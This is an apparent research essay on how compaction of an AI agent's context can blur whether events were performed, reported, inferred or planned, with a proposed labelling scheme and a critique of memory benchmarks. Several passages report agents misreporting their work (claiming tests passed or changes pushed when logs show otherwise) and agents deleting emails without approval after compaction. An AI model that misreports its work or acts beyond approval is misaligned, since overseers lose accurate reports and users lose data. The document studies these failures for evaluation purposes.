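# Measuring whether an AI agent's compacted memory still separates what it did, was told, inferred and planned

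## Compaction and memory for source

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by using tools in a loop, for example running a command and using the result to decide what to do next. A long task produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the software that runs the agent replaces the older part of its history with a shorter text, usually a summary, and the agent continues from there. Engineers call this compaction. A summary can preserve the content of an event but lose its source, meaning whether the agent did it, was told about it, inferred it or only planned it. A planned step may then look like finished work, or a guess like a finding. Psychologists have studied the same confusion in human memory since at least the early 1980s, and many of their methods can be used on agents with some changes.

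### What the context holds and why it fills

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so each time the agent has to act, the software sends the model the record so far, and the model works from that alone. This input is called the context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) that go into the model when it generates text. An agent's context starts with the operator's standing instructions, followed by the user's messages, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results, and its reasoning, which is the working text a model writes before it answers or acts and which users often cannot see. The event log is the full record of these entries before any compaction.

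Every turn of the loop adds to the record, and nothing leaves it by default. One tool call can add a whole source file or several pages of test output, so tool-heavy work fills the window fast, as Navid (2025) warns in *Automatic context compaction*. In a coding session that Woolford and Suzuki describe in *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), 333 entries nearly filled a window of 176,128 tokens before the agent had written any of the extension its user wanted. If a request exceeds the window, the model's provider rejects it and the session stalls. To prevent this, the agent software described in Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* compacts automatically when its estimate of the token count passes 90 percent of the window.

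Models also recall what is in a context less accurately as it grows, even before it is full, an effect known as context rot. Anthropic attributes this partly to the transformer architecture, in which every token can attend to every other, so that n tokens make n² pairs. It expects context windows of all sizes to have this problem, so a bigger window would delay compaction but not remove the need for it.

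### Two families of compaction

A compactor is the model or fixed procedure that produces the shorter text. Woolford and Suzuki sort compactors by how they choose what to keep.

To summarize a session, a model reads the history and writes a shorter version, selecting content by guessing what the rest of the session will need. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the summary is meant to keep design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and to drop redundant tool output. As Anthropic described the procedure in 2025, the agent then continues from the summary and the five files it had opened most recently. Pi, an open-source program for running coding agents, asks for a summary under fixed headings, including "progress" and "next steps". If an item is placed under the wrong one of these two headings, the summary records a plan as something already done, or the reverse, even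 if the item's wording is unchanged.

Mechanical compactors apply the same rule to every session, keeping, shortening or dropping entries according to their type and position, without a model reading the history. The mildest version only deletes old tool results. Anthropic's *Context editing* offers developers that option and another that clears the model's old reasoning. Some mechanical compactors also store the full record outside the context and give the agent a tool to search it, so the choice of what matters can wait until the agent knows what it needs.

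Woolford and Suzuki compared Pi's default summary with two mechanical compactors, the popular add-on pi-vcc and their own transparent-compact-pi (TC). The three treat the parts of the log differently, which shows how much the two families can vary.

| | Pi default | pi-vcc | TC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced by | the model that runs the session | fixed rules | fixed rules |
| User's messages | restated | first request, cut short | all, word for word |
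| Agent's visible prose | restated | latest stretch only | all, word for word, in order |
| Tool calls | restated | one line each, latest stretch only | a short signature for every call |
| Reasoning | never reaches the summariser | removed | removed |
| Search of the old record | none | returns entries as recorded | returns findings labelled by source, reasoning included |

None of the three keeps the agent's reasoning in the new context. That matters for memory for source, because an agent is likely to weigh its guesses and form its plans in its reasoning. In the session that Woolford and Suzuki studied, the agent stated its main design decision only in its reasoning.

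Keeping the original wording helps preserve the difference between what an agent planned and what it did. If the agent wrote that it was about to check something, the sentence still states an intention after TC has pruned everything around it, and a tool call still looks like a tool call. A summariser has to reword both, and its choice of tense can change what reads as settled. Mechanical pruning can also lose information. In the session above, pi-vcc's digest showed that the agent had read a certain file but left out what the agent had concluded from it.

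Compactors also differ in what they tell the agent about the compacted text. Pi's notice says that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation. Claude Code's adds that the summary may be out of date and gives the location of the full transcript, but tells the agent to continue "as if the break never happened". TC's notice lists the kinds of content removed and is the only one of the three that tells the agent to "distinguish earlier claims from supporting evidence", but the agent must still work out where each claim came from.

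### A migration that never ran

Suppose an agent is adding a phone-number field to a company's customer records. To do this, it needs a database migration, which is a script that changes a database's structure, here by adding a column to a table. The log shows that the agent wrote the script and tested it on a copy of the database. In its last message before its context window filled, the agent said it would run the migration on the live database and then deploy the new code. The summary reads: "Wrote and tested the phone-number migration and ran it on the live database. Next: deploy."

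Nearly all of this summary is correct. An agent that continues from it could say which field the user wanted, what the script was for and what comes after it. It would have good content recall, the ability to state what someone said or did, regardless of source. But it would fail at source attribution, the assignment of a remembered event to the class it came from, because it would count a planned event as a performed one. It would therefore skip that step and deploy the code, which queries a column that does not exist, and pages that load a customer's record would start to fail.

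The opposite error can make the agent repeat a step. If the log shows that the migration ran but the summary lists it under next steps, the agent may run it again. Often this does no harm, because many migration tools record which scripts they have applied and will not apply one twice. But if the agent runs a script by hand that raises every price by five percent, repeating it raises prices a second time.

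User complaints suggest that such errors happen. Woolford and Suzuki collected reports of agents that, after compaction, redid finished work, acted on plans the user had not yet approved, or mixed up who had said what. These reports are not enough to determine the cause. An agent may redo its work because the summary lists the work as a plan, which is a source error, or because the summary omits it, which is ordinary forgetting. The two look the same from outside but need different repairs, since a longer summary might fix the forgetting but not the source error.

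### Source memory in people

People make the migration mistake with medication too. Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* describes someone who has to decide whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it. The person remembers the content in either case, but not whether the memory comes from an act or a thought. As with the migration, a wrong decision could lead them to skip a step, here a dose, or repeat it.

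In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye named this kind of judgement reality monitoring, the process by which people tell memories of things they perceived from memories of things they thought or imagined. A perceived event usually leaves more detail about sensations, time and place, while an imagined one usually leaves more trace of the mental work involved, which the literature calls cognitive operations. People can weigh these features against each other or, as *Monitoring what is real* describes, compare the memory with similar earlier ones. Plans belong with imaginings here, because *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* counts thinking through a plan among the memories that originate in the self. It puts a person's own actions in that group too, so the pill-taker has to separate two memories that both originate in the self.

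*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) extended reality monitoring into a wider theory, the source monitoring framework, which covers any question about where a memory came from, such as which friend told a story, whether news was on the radio or television, or whether something was a dream. Its central claim is that people infer a memory's source from whatever features come to mind, because memories do not normally include a label stating their source. For example, someone who remembers the sound of a news item but no pictures will probably conclude that they heard it on the radio.

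On this account, errors come from the same procedure that gives the right answer most of the time. It sometimes fails because the features of memories from different sources overlap. For example, some dreams are more vivid than some memories of real events. Most source judgements are quick and rely on the general feel of the memory, but people may slow down and reason when a mistake would be serious. A man who clearly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party may then remember that Frank was out of town that week. Johnson and Mitchell list several conditions that raise the error rate, including divided attention, too little time to judge, lax standards of evidence, and similarity between the events.

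Inferences get into memory the same way. People who heard that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remember hearing that he broke it. They drew that conclusion while listening and later remembered it as part of the sentence. An agent's summary can contain the same error if it reports something the agent only inferred as something it observed.

A person can remember a fact without any recollection of learning it. *Retrieval without Recollection* (Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan, 1984) studied this condition, called source amnesia, in patients with memory disorders. One of two experimenters read the patient made-up statements about famous and unknown people. After a delay, the experimenters separately tested the patient's memory for the statements and for their source. Because the statements were fictional, the patient could not have learned them anywhere else.

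Healthy memory has a milder form of the same split between item memory, which is recognising that something came up before, and source memory, which is remembering where it came from. In *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) use the 1993 framework to explain that an incomplete memory may be enough to recognise an item, while naming its source takes more complete information. One guess, from an imperfect analogy with human memory, is that a compactor that discards detail would damage an agent's source attribution before its recognition.

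### What an agent has to judge from

After compaction, an agent has only text to judge from, and another model call may have written that text. The person with the pills can search their memory for the taste of the tablet or the coldness of the glass, but the agent in the migration example has a sentence saying that it ran the script and no trace of the run to check it against.

Before compaction, the agent can track sources more easily than a person can, because its log labels each entry as a user's message, a tool call, a tool result and so on. The labels do not settle every question, since a message from the agent may describe something it did or something it intends to do. But if the log contains no call that runs the migration, the agent almost certainly did not run it. A summary turns the entries into prose, and the labels are lost unless the summariser writes them into the text.

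Compaction splits the judgement about source between a writer, the model that produces the compacted text, and a reader, the model that continues from it. The two can be the same model and still have different information. By default, Pi has the session's own model write the summary, but under separate instructions and without the earlier reasoning. The writer decides what happened, and the reader receives that decision as a plain statement. In Woolford and Suzuki's replays of their session, the agent had found a way to change how Pi copies text, but many of the summaries stated that no extension could do it. One agent that continued from such a summary wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no public way to make the change. That conclusion came from the summariser, and Woolford and Suzuki call the agent's remark a classic source-monitoring error. They use words like "belief"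 and "intention" to describe behaviour and make no claim about what goes on inside the model. The error can be identified from behaviour alone, because the remark conflicts with the log.

An agent can check its summary in ways that a forgetful person may not be able to check a memory. It can query the database to see whether a column exists, and if it has a recovery tool, it can search the old log. But it needs some reason to doubt the summary before it does either, and a fluent sentence in the past tense gives it none. People who test the agent have an easier task than psychologists, who usually have to stage an event to know for certain where a memory came from. If the testers saved the event log from an ordinary working session, they already have a record of the calls the agent made and the messages it received.

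## Defining performed, reported, inferred and planned events

An event log lists calls, results and messages in order, but does not sort them into what the agent did, was told, inferred and planned. A tester has to sort them before scoring any answer, and two testers who define these categories differently would get different error rates from the same agent. The definitions below depend on what the log contains because the summary's wording is what is being tested.

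### The four classes

An event counts as performed if the log contains both a call that the agent made and the result that came back. The agent's own account of its work is not enough. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' closing reports with the logs of real sessions. In one session the agent reported that all tests passed, but the only commands it had executed were searches through test files. The log must include the result because a call alone shows only that the agent requested something. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, apply a similar standard to reading. They count content as read only if it entered the agent's context through a tool call, so a command that names a file is not enough to show that the agent read it.

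A reported event is one stated by a user or another agent, or in a document or tool output. One log entry can produce two events. For example, if an agent fetches a web page that lists a software library as obsolete, fetching the page is a performed event and the library's obsolescence is a reported one.

For an inferred event, the log must contain a conclusion that the agent drew and that no earlier entry states. The conclusion may follow strictly from a tool's output or be a guess. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searches a mailbox. The search result includes the number of emails from Alice, but the agent infers from the emails that Alice is worried about a deadline.

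A planned event is an action that the agent has said it will take but has not yet taken. Psychologists call memory for such intentions prospective memory, and *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) distinguishes it from knowledge of how a kind of work usually goes. The steps in a stored migration checklist therefore become planned events only when the agent says it will follow them. Similarly, a user's request for a phone-number field is something the agent was told, and the plan begins when the agent says what it will do in response.

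### Twelve events from the migration

The table below covers twelve log entries from the migration example, leaving out routine file reads. Each row shows one event from an entry, with its label as of entry 8 and as of entry 12. The subagent in entry 11 is a second agent that the main agent started to do part of the work.

| | Entry in the log | Event | Class after entry 8 | Class after entry 12 |
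|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for a phone-number field and mentions that the tests passed this morning | The tests passed | reported | reported |
| 2 | The agent writes that it will try the migration on a copy of the database first | Migrating the copy | planned | performed |
| 3 | The agent writes that it will add a test for foreign numbers later | Adding that test | planned | planned |
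| 4 | The agent reasons that nothing else writes to the customer table | Nothing else writes to the table | inferred | inferred |
| 5 | Call to save the migration script; result: saved | Writing the script | performed | performed |
| 6 | Call for a dry run on the live database; result: a list of the commands the script would send | Doing a dry run | performed | performed |
| 7 | Call to migrate the copy; result: "connection refused" | Trying to migrate the copy | performed (failed) | performed (failed) |
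| 8 | The agent reasons that the copy's server must be off | The copy's server was off | inferred | reported |
| 9 | Call to check the server's status; result: "stopped" | Checking the status | – | performed |
| 10 | Call to start the server and migrate the copy; result: "migration complete" | The copy's migration is complete | – | reported |
| 11 | The subagent writes that it has added the field to the customer form | The form has the new field | – | reported |
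| 12 | The agent writes that it will now migrate the live database and then deploy | Migrating the live database | – | planned |

### Hard cases

In entry 7 the agent tried to migrate the copy and got an error. The event is classed as performed because the agent made a call and received a result, but it performed an attempt, not a completed migration. The tester should record the outcome next to the class and leave the plan from entry 2 open, because no call has carried it out yet. Labelling the failed call as planned would erase the attempt, and the agent may then repeat it unchanged. If a call times out, it may have done part of its work, so the agent should check the database before trying again.

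A dry run, as in entry 6, makes a program list what it would do without doing it. The agent performed the dry run but not the migration, so the event's description matters more here than its class. "Ran the migration script on the live database" could pass as a description of entry 6, but it would lead the next agent to deploy. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a similar error, in which an agent reported that it had pushed changes to a remote copy of the code when it had only edited files and displayed the pending changes.

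When the copy's migration runs in entry 10, the output is "migration complete". The agent performed the run, but the completion is a reported event, with the script as its source. A script can print that line even if its earlier steps failed, so the agent has to query the database for the new column to check that the migration worked. Applied strictly, this reasoning would make every result a reported event, because the "saved" in entry 5 also comes from a tool. A workable rule is to use "performed" for the agent's own actions and "reported" for a state of the world that the agent knows only from output. Basu instead gives direct tool output its own class, with the highest confidence. That suits a system that checks whether an agent quoted its tools correctly, but a correctly quoted message can still be wrong.

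The user's remark that the tests passed counts as a reported event, even if the user ran them and read the results correctly, because the agent ran no tests itself. The agent has written new code since then, so it should run the tests before it deploys. If it remembers the user's result as its own recent run, it may skip them.

From the main agent's point of view, a subagent's work is also reported. The main agent performed the call that started the subagent, but it received only a message about the form, so it should look at the form before it deploys. Smyth and colleagues pool the files that subagents read with those that the main agent read, because they want to know how much of the material the whole run covered. In a test of source memory, pooling would hide cases where the main agent mistakes a subagent's work for its own. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that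 its model Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format in which each session has its own log, which can name the session that started it. A tester can use such logs to check whether the subagent edited the form, but the event counts as reported whether or not it did.

A claim with two sources can have two correct labels. Suppose the agent deduces from the code that phone numbers can have at most 15 digits, and later reads the same limit in a specification. Either entry is enough to establish the claim, so "inferred" and "reported" are both truthful answers, and the tester should accept either or leave the event out. But two entries can share one source, as when the subagent merely repeats what the user said about the tests. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes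 a memory design that counts claims as independent only if they trace back to entirely separate origins.

Other claims combine parts from different sources. "The user wants a phone field of at most 15 digits" may join the user's request to a limit that appears only in the specification. The tester should split this claim into two events and label each. If a memory system has already merged the parts, the tester can fall back on the rule in *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026), whose labelled memory store keeps every source of a merged entry and gives the whole entry the lowest trust level among them. This is reasonable when a claim depends on all its parts, since one unreliable part makes the whole claim unreliable, but it would be too strict when each source fully supports the claim.

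### Labels change with time

Two of the first eight labels in the table change by the end of the log. In entry 2 the agent intended to migrate the copy, but by entry 10 it had done so, so a summary that still lists the migration as a plan is wrong. The log keeps the original statement, which remains good evidence of what the agent meant to do at that point.

Planning a step does not mean that the agent will perform it. In 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned 27.7 percent of their planned steps on average. The test for foreign numbers is still planned after entry 12, however long ago the agent mentioned it. If the agent had said it was dropping the test, it would no longer intend to run it, and the tester should leave the event out instead of forcing it into a class.

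A memory system can apply this rule through verb tense. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026) describes a running text memory for robots that puts finished steps in the past tense and the next step in the future. In its example, a robot that is moving towards a radio later records that it moved there and is going to pick the radio up. The model is meant to make that change only when the robot's current observation supports it.

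The guess in entry 8, that the server was off, also changes class, but for a different reason. The claim becomes reported when the status check returns "stopped", because a tool result now supports it independently of the guess. He and Yu formally require this independence. In their system, an entry can become an observation or an attributed report only if none of the entries it depends on is a guess or other unverified material. The system adds a new entry for the better-supported claim and never overwrites the old one. A guess that turns out wrong can be handled the same way. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) describes a design in which a contradicted claim stays in the log and a new record notes the contradiction.

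A test result can support a guess without directly showing that it is true. For example, an agent might suspect that a missing index makes a page slow, add the index and see the page speed up. The tool output contains only the loading times, so the agent still has to infer that the missing index was the cause. That claim has better support than before, but it still counts as inferred.

The record of an event can also become outdated without changing class. The user's statement about the tests is still a report after entry 12, but it describes code that the agent has since changed. *WorldLines* (2026), a benchmark for robots that keep track of a changing environment, includes a memory system that treats a fact's freshness separately from its source. A fact that the robot observed directly counts as fresh until a later event could have altered it, but a fact that someone told the robot never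 counts as fresh.

Every label needs a cut-off, the point in the log up to which the tester reads. For a compaction, the natural cut-off is the last entry the compactor received, so an agent that compacts five times needs five cut-offs and five sets of labels. If the agent has made a call but the result has not arrived by the cut-off, the event fits neither performed nor planned, and the tester should leave it out. After compaction, the tester gives the agent a probe, which is a test question about one event. If the agent has kept working since the cut-off, a correct "planned" label may be out of date by the time of the probe.

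### Source, truth and certainty

None of the four classes implies that a claim is true. The user may be right about the tests, and the agent may be wrong that nothing else writes to the customer table. In He and Yu's model, a false claim can be in the memory store, come from an authenticated sender and satisfy every rule of evidence, while a true claim can fail those rules.

Certainty is also separate from whether something was reported or inferred. If a tool reports that 42 tests ran and 40 passed, the agent can infer that two did not pass and be as sure of that as of the report itself, although no entry records it. But the agent may have good reason to doubt a report from a subagent that has been wrong before.

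The source of a claim is scored separately from its truth. Suppose an agent concludes that nothing else writes to the customer table, but a billing program does. A summary that reads "the agent concluded that nothing else writes to the table" passes on a false belief but gets its source right, so the next agent can see that the belief may need checking. A summary that reads "a search confirmed that nothing else writes to the table" makes a source error, because the log contains no such search. It would still be a source error if the claim were true.

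### How to label a log

The tester should set the cut-off first, then let a program do as much of the labelling as it can. In Kainan and Hershman's format, a call and its result are separate entries that share an identifier, and each entry has a type and a time. A program can pair these entries to find every completed call and every call that never got an answer. Simple rules for each tool can then identify failures by their error messages and dry runs by the options in the call. A program can also read some plans, because many coding agents keep a task list through a tool, but these lists do not replace the plans in an agent's prose. In 535 sessions that had both, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found little overlap between the two (0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1). They explain that a task list usually follows the user's request and comes early, whereas plans in prose come later and concern the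 next few changes to the code.

A reader has to break the agent's messages and reasoning into single claims and decide whether each one is an intention, a conclusion or a restatement of something earlier. A language model can make a first pass, but its mistakes tend to follow a pattern. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 171 planned steps that a model had extracted and found 33 that the text did not state. The model had turned descriptions of a fix into intentions, or had taken steps from a plan that the agent was describing rather than proposing. Another model, which judged whether log entries supported the agents' claims, accepted 67 percent of a sample, compared with 36 percent under human coding. A model's judgment that an agent performed something therefore needs a matching call to support it.

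A developer could also ask the agent to tag its own claims as it writes. Basu's system does this, and 85 to 92 percent of responses complied, depending on the model. Such tags may help users, but they cannot serve as the answer key because the test is meant to measure the agent's judgement about its sources.

Labellers can also mislabel a claim when the agent repeats it. Suppose the agent had begun its message in entry 12 with "Tests pass, so next I'll migrate the live database." A labeller who looked only at that message would see the agent asserting a test result and might label it performed or inferred. The claim came from the user in entry 1, so it is reported. The label should follow the entry that establishes the whole claim, not the latest one to repeat it. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a tool that lets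 a reviewer trace an agent's final claim back to the action, file and check behind it.

Making the labeller copy out the words that justify each label also helps. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, cite the source monitoring framework of 1993 and build a similar requirement into an agent's memory, where every claim must point to the verbatim passage that supports it. For a performed event, the labeller would copy the call and its result. If the labeller can find neither a passage nor a call, the event is not in the log.

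Each label should contain the class, the number of the entry that established the event, the cut-off and, where they apply, the outcome and the speaker. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' work to its evidence, recommends recording the source type and time when the agent first writes something to memory, which would spare a tester much of this reconstruction.

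### Too few classes, or too many

Other researchers use longer lists. He and Yu have nine classes, Basu has six, and *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for memory in software agents, has eight, though it does not present them as the best possible set. Four classes look crude beside these, because they group a failed attempt with a finished job, and a user's statement with a stranger's web page. But none of the three longer lists has a class for a step the agent intends to take and has not taken, so the event at the centre of the migration example would not properly fit any of them. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does include pending actions in its inventory of what an agent needs to carry across a compaction.

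One could also argue for fewer classes. Human reality monitoring separates memories into two, those of outside events and those of a person's own thoughts. An engineer who worries only about skipped and repeated steps could use just "done" and "not done".

The choice of categories should depend on what the agent ought to do next. It should build on a completed step and carry out a planned one, and merging those two categories produces the migration error. The agent should consider the source of a report and verify it directly when much depends on the answer. It should check an inference by going back to the premises or running a test. Merging reported with inferred events would do less harm, since both can call for a check, but the checks are different. Basu's system checks an inference by looking for its premises in the tool records, and a cited source by confirming that the agent fetched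 it. An agent that mistakes its own guess for the user's statement may also treat a question the user never considered as settled.

Some finer distinctions also matter by the same standard. Failed attempts should be distinguishable from completed ones because they need a repair. The speaker matters too, since a user may have the right to approve a change to the live database but a web page does not. The label's outcome and speaker fields can record these differences without adding classes, so a tester can score the four classes alone or with the extra detail. Splitting the classes from the start would leave very few events in each, and the example log already has only one inferred event at its final cut-off.

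An agent that remembers a failed migration as a successful one has still put it in the right class, so a score based only on the four classes would miss the error. Tests of agents that change live systems should therefore also score whether the agent remembers the outcome correctly.

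## Why tests of content recall miss source errors

An agent can score well on existing benchmarks for AI memory after losing every trace of where its memories came from, if two premises are true. The first is that these benchmarks consist mostly of questions about content. The second is that a reader can answer such questions from a text that attributes nothing to anyone. A tester who used a benchmark score to save the time of labelling an event log could then miss source errors.

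### One summary with and without its sources

The migration example shows that an agent can still answer content questions correctly when its memory no longer records where the content came from. The table below lists six events from the log as they stood after entry 12. The left column is a summary that gives the correct source for each event. The next column gives the same content as notes that leave out who said what and the verbs that mark a step as finished or intended.

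| With attributions | Attributions removed | Content question | Answer | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user said that the tests passed this morning. | Tests passed this morning. | When did the tests pass? | This morning | reported |
| The agent wrote the script that adds the phone-number column. | Script that adds the phone-number column. | What does the script add? | The phone-number column | performed |
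| The agent concluded that nothing else writes to the customer table. | Nothing else writes to the customer table. | Which table does nothing else write to? | The customer table | inferred |
| A subagent reported that the customer form has the new field. | New field on the customer form. | Which form has the new field? | The customer form | reported |
| The agent plans to add a test for foreign numbers. | Test for foreign numbers. | Which numbers does the extra test cover? | Foreign ones | planned |
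| The agent plans to migrate the live database before it deploys. | Migration of the live database before deployment. | Which database's migration comes before deployment? | The live one | planned |

Both versions score six out of six on the content questions. A reader can also identify all six classes from the first version, but none from the notes. Guessing evenly among the four classes would get one and a half right on average. A reader might do a little better by judging plausibility, since the line about the customer table sounds like a conclusion, but that would be a guess based on agents in general rather than a memory of what this one did.

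A summary can also misstate its sources, which is worse than losing them. Suppose it said that the agent had run the tests itself, added the form field and the foreign-number test, and migrated the live database, but still had to write the script. Suppose it also said that the user had told the agent that nothing else writes to the table. All six items would be in the wrong class, but the content score would still be six out of six.

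The result does not depend on this example. Each event has a content *c* and a source *s*, and a content question is one whose answer depends only on *c*. Removing or changing *s* therefore changes neither the answers to content questions nor the average score. This makes the premise about content questions close to a definition, so the argument depends mostly on the claim about existing tests. The conclusion is also modest, because it allows that the content and source scores may rise and fall together in practice. A compactor that keeps more detail may well keep more sources, but the content score alone is not enough to establish this.

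Some questions that seem to be only about content also require knowing the source. A reader of the notes could not say which databases the agent has migrated, because the notes also mention the live one. A tester judging a benchmark therefore has to look at what its questions require, not just at its category names.

### What the memory benchmarks ask

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a set of long conversations between two invented people, with questions about the conversations. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested chat assistants on their past sessions with a user. MemoryAgentBench, from *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026), gives an agent long texts piece by piece, so it has to build a memory as it reads. BEAM, from *Beyond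 a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025), has conversations ranging from 100,000 tokens in its smallest version, BEAM-100K, to 10 million.

| Benchmark | Questions | What they cover | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 1,986 | single facts, combined facts, dates and order, background knowledge, unanswerable questions | word overlap with a reference answer, or a judge model |
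| LongMemEval | 500 | statements by the user, statements by the assistant, preferences, combined sessions, dates, updated facts | share of correct answers |
| MemoryAgentBench | 2,071 | retrieval, learning from examples, understanding long texts, replacing outdated facts | mostly share of correct answers |
| BEAM-100K | 400 | ten categories, including contradictions, order of events, summaries and unanswerable questions | a judge model with a rubric for each category |

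None of these categories tests source, though some of the questions come close to doing so. LoCoMo names the speaker of every turn, and *ENGRAM* (2025), which describes a memory system, argues that this design tests who said what as well as content. But the answerable questions don't require a system to store who said what. When Melanie, one of LoCoMo's fictional speakers, mentions a race she ran, the system needs the speaker's name to work out who ran. Once it has stored "Melanie ran a charity race", it can answer correctly without a record of whether Melanie or her friend Caroline said so. *Beyond Recall* (2026) describes LoCoMo's targets as literal recalls from the session history.

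LoCoMo's unanswerable questions, which the benchmark labels adversarial, penalise a system more for losing track of people. Some swap the speakers. One asks what Caroline realised after her charity race, although the race was Melanie's. A system that stored the race without a name will probably give Melanie's answer and lose the point. These are the closest LoCoMo comes to source questions, but the scoring reveals little about whether a system tracks sources. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) scores an answer to an adversarial question as 1 if it contains "no information available" and 0 otherwise. A system that refused every question would get full marks for the category, and a correct refusal does not show whether the system knew whose race it was or had forgotten the race.

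Many papers also leave these 446 questions out. *Mem0* (2025), which describes a widely used memory system, cites their lack of reference answers as the reason. According to *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026), most of the systems it compares do not support such questions. *ContextFact* (November 2026) still reports results for only the other 1,540. *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026) is an exception and scores all 1,986. Even the full set could not detect the migration error, because a memory system that reads LoCoMo only observes two people talking. Everything it learns is therefore a report from someone else rather than a record of its own actions.

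LongMemEval gets closer to an agent's situation, because the system under test plays the assistant. But its 56 questions about what the assistant said don't test whether the system can tell its own statements from the user's, because their wording already identifies the speaker. In results that the software company Vectorize published for its own memory system, one question asks for the seventh job "in the list you provided" (the correct answer is "Transcriptionist"), and another asks for two companies "you mentioned". These questions will catch a system that stores only what the user says. But a system that kept the list of jobs without recording who made it could still answer the first question, so a test of source would have to ask who made the list.

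MemoryAgentBench tests what Hu and colleagues call selective forgetting. The agent reads facts and then statements that contradict them, and is told to trust the later ones. That rule suits updates from a single reliable source, but it would fail if a user stated which server hosts the database and the agent later guessed a different one, because the guess would be weaker evidence than the user's statement.

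BEAM's questions about contradictions could depend on source when different speakers make the conflicting statements, but a category average combines those cases with the rest. Scores on BEAM fall as histories get longer. On Tavakoli and colleagues' project page, the model Llama 4 Maverick with their memory system LIGHT averages 0.359 at 500,000 tokens and 0.266 at 10 million. Lost sources might account for part of that fall, but the averages don't isolate their effect.

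The scoring would often miss a wrong attribution even if an agent volunteered one. If the reference answer is just "Transcriptionist", a judge model can't use it to check what the agent's answer says about who made the list. Judges can also be lenient about content. Penfield Labs (2026) found in *We audited LoCoMo* that a judge accepted up to 63 percent of deliberately wrong answers, and that 99 of the 1,540 reference answers contained errors that affect scores.

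### Tests made for compaction

Some tests written specifically for compaction also miss source errors, even though a compactor rewrites the record of an agent's own work. An independent researcher's *Preprint on LLM context compaction* reused 234 facts from LongMemEval, embedded them in contexts of 190,000 tokens and varied how much the compactor removed. It measures how many facts survive, so it has the same gap as LongMemEval.

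Factory's *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025) comes closer to testing memory for source. Factory, which makes a coding agent, compacted real programming sessions with more than 36,000 messages, using its own method and methods from OpenAI and Anthropic, then questioned the agent about facts ("What was the original error message?"), changed files, next steps and past decisions. A judge model graded the answers from 0 to 5 on six dimensions. Factory's method averaged 3.70, Anthropic's 3.44 and OpenAI's 3.35.

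The question "Which files have we modified?" requires the agent to separate files it changed from files it only read or meant to change, and one grading criterion covers awareness of pending tasks. Both come close to testing whether the agent can tell what it did from what it planned. The agents scored lowest, between 2.19 and 2.45, on the dimension that covers files. But a low score there could mean either that an agent forgot a file or that it remembered the file and was wrong about what it had done to it. The dimension also includes memory for function names and error messages, and "we" does not separate the agent's edits from the user's.

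Factory's judge may also lack the evidence to spot a source error. It receives the question, the answer and the compacted text, but the correct answer only "when available". Without the correct answer, if a summary wrongly recorded that the agent had migrated the live database, an agent that repeated this would match the only evidence the judge had.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction preserves standing instructions, such as not deleting any emails until the user confirms. Their test suite is CONPACT, which was called COMPINT when the paper was titled *Lost in Compaction*. They inserted an instruction into a long history, compacted the history and measured retention and compliance. Retention, the share of cases in which a judge model finds the instruction in the compacted text, averaged only 17 percent. Compliance is the share of cases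 in which a model continuing from that text is given two options and picks the one that respects the instruction.

A model may choose the right option without having seen the instruction, so Wang and colleagues also correct for that:

ER = (*c*<sub>comp</sub> − *c*<sub>none</sub>) / (*c*<sub>top</sub> − *c*<sub>none</sub>)

ER stands for effective retention, *c*<sub>comp</sub> is compliance after compaction, *c*<sub>none</sub> is compliance when the model sees the full history without the instruction, and *c*<sub>top</sub> is compliance when the instruction comes directly after the compacted text. If these were 60, 50 and 90 percent, ER would be 10/40, or 0.25, so a quarter of the instruction's effect would have survived.

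This goes beyond recall by checking what the model does, but it does not test whether the model can identify who gave the instruction. Suppose a summary reads "The agent is waiting for confirmation before it deletes anything." A judge could reasonably find the instruction there, and the next model might comply. But the sentence presents the user's order as the agent's own decision, which the agent may treat as open to change.

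One of the paper's experiments appears to include a source error. The user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act yet. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing without approval in 100 sessions, but after compaction it deleted emails without approval in 30. In the session that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the summary dropped the instruction and changed the request for suggestions into a task to delete emails. The summary therefore attributed to the user a request they never made, but the retention score counts only the missing instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. The altered task may explain some of these deletions, though the experiment did not isolate its effect.

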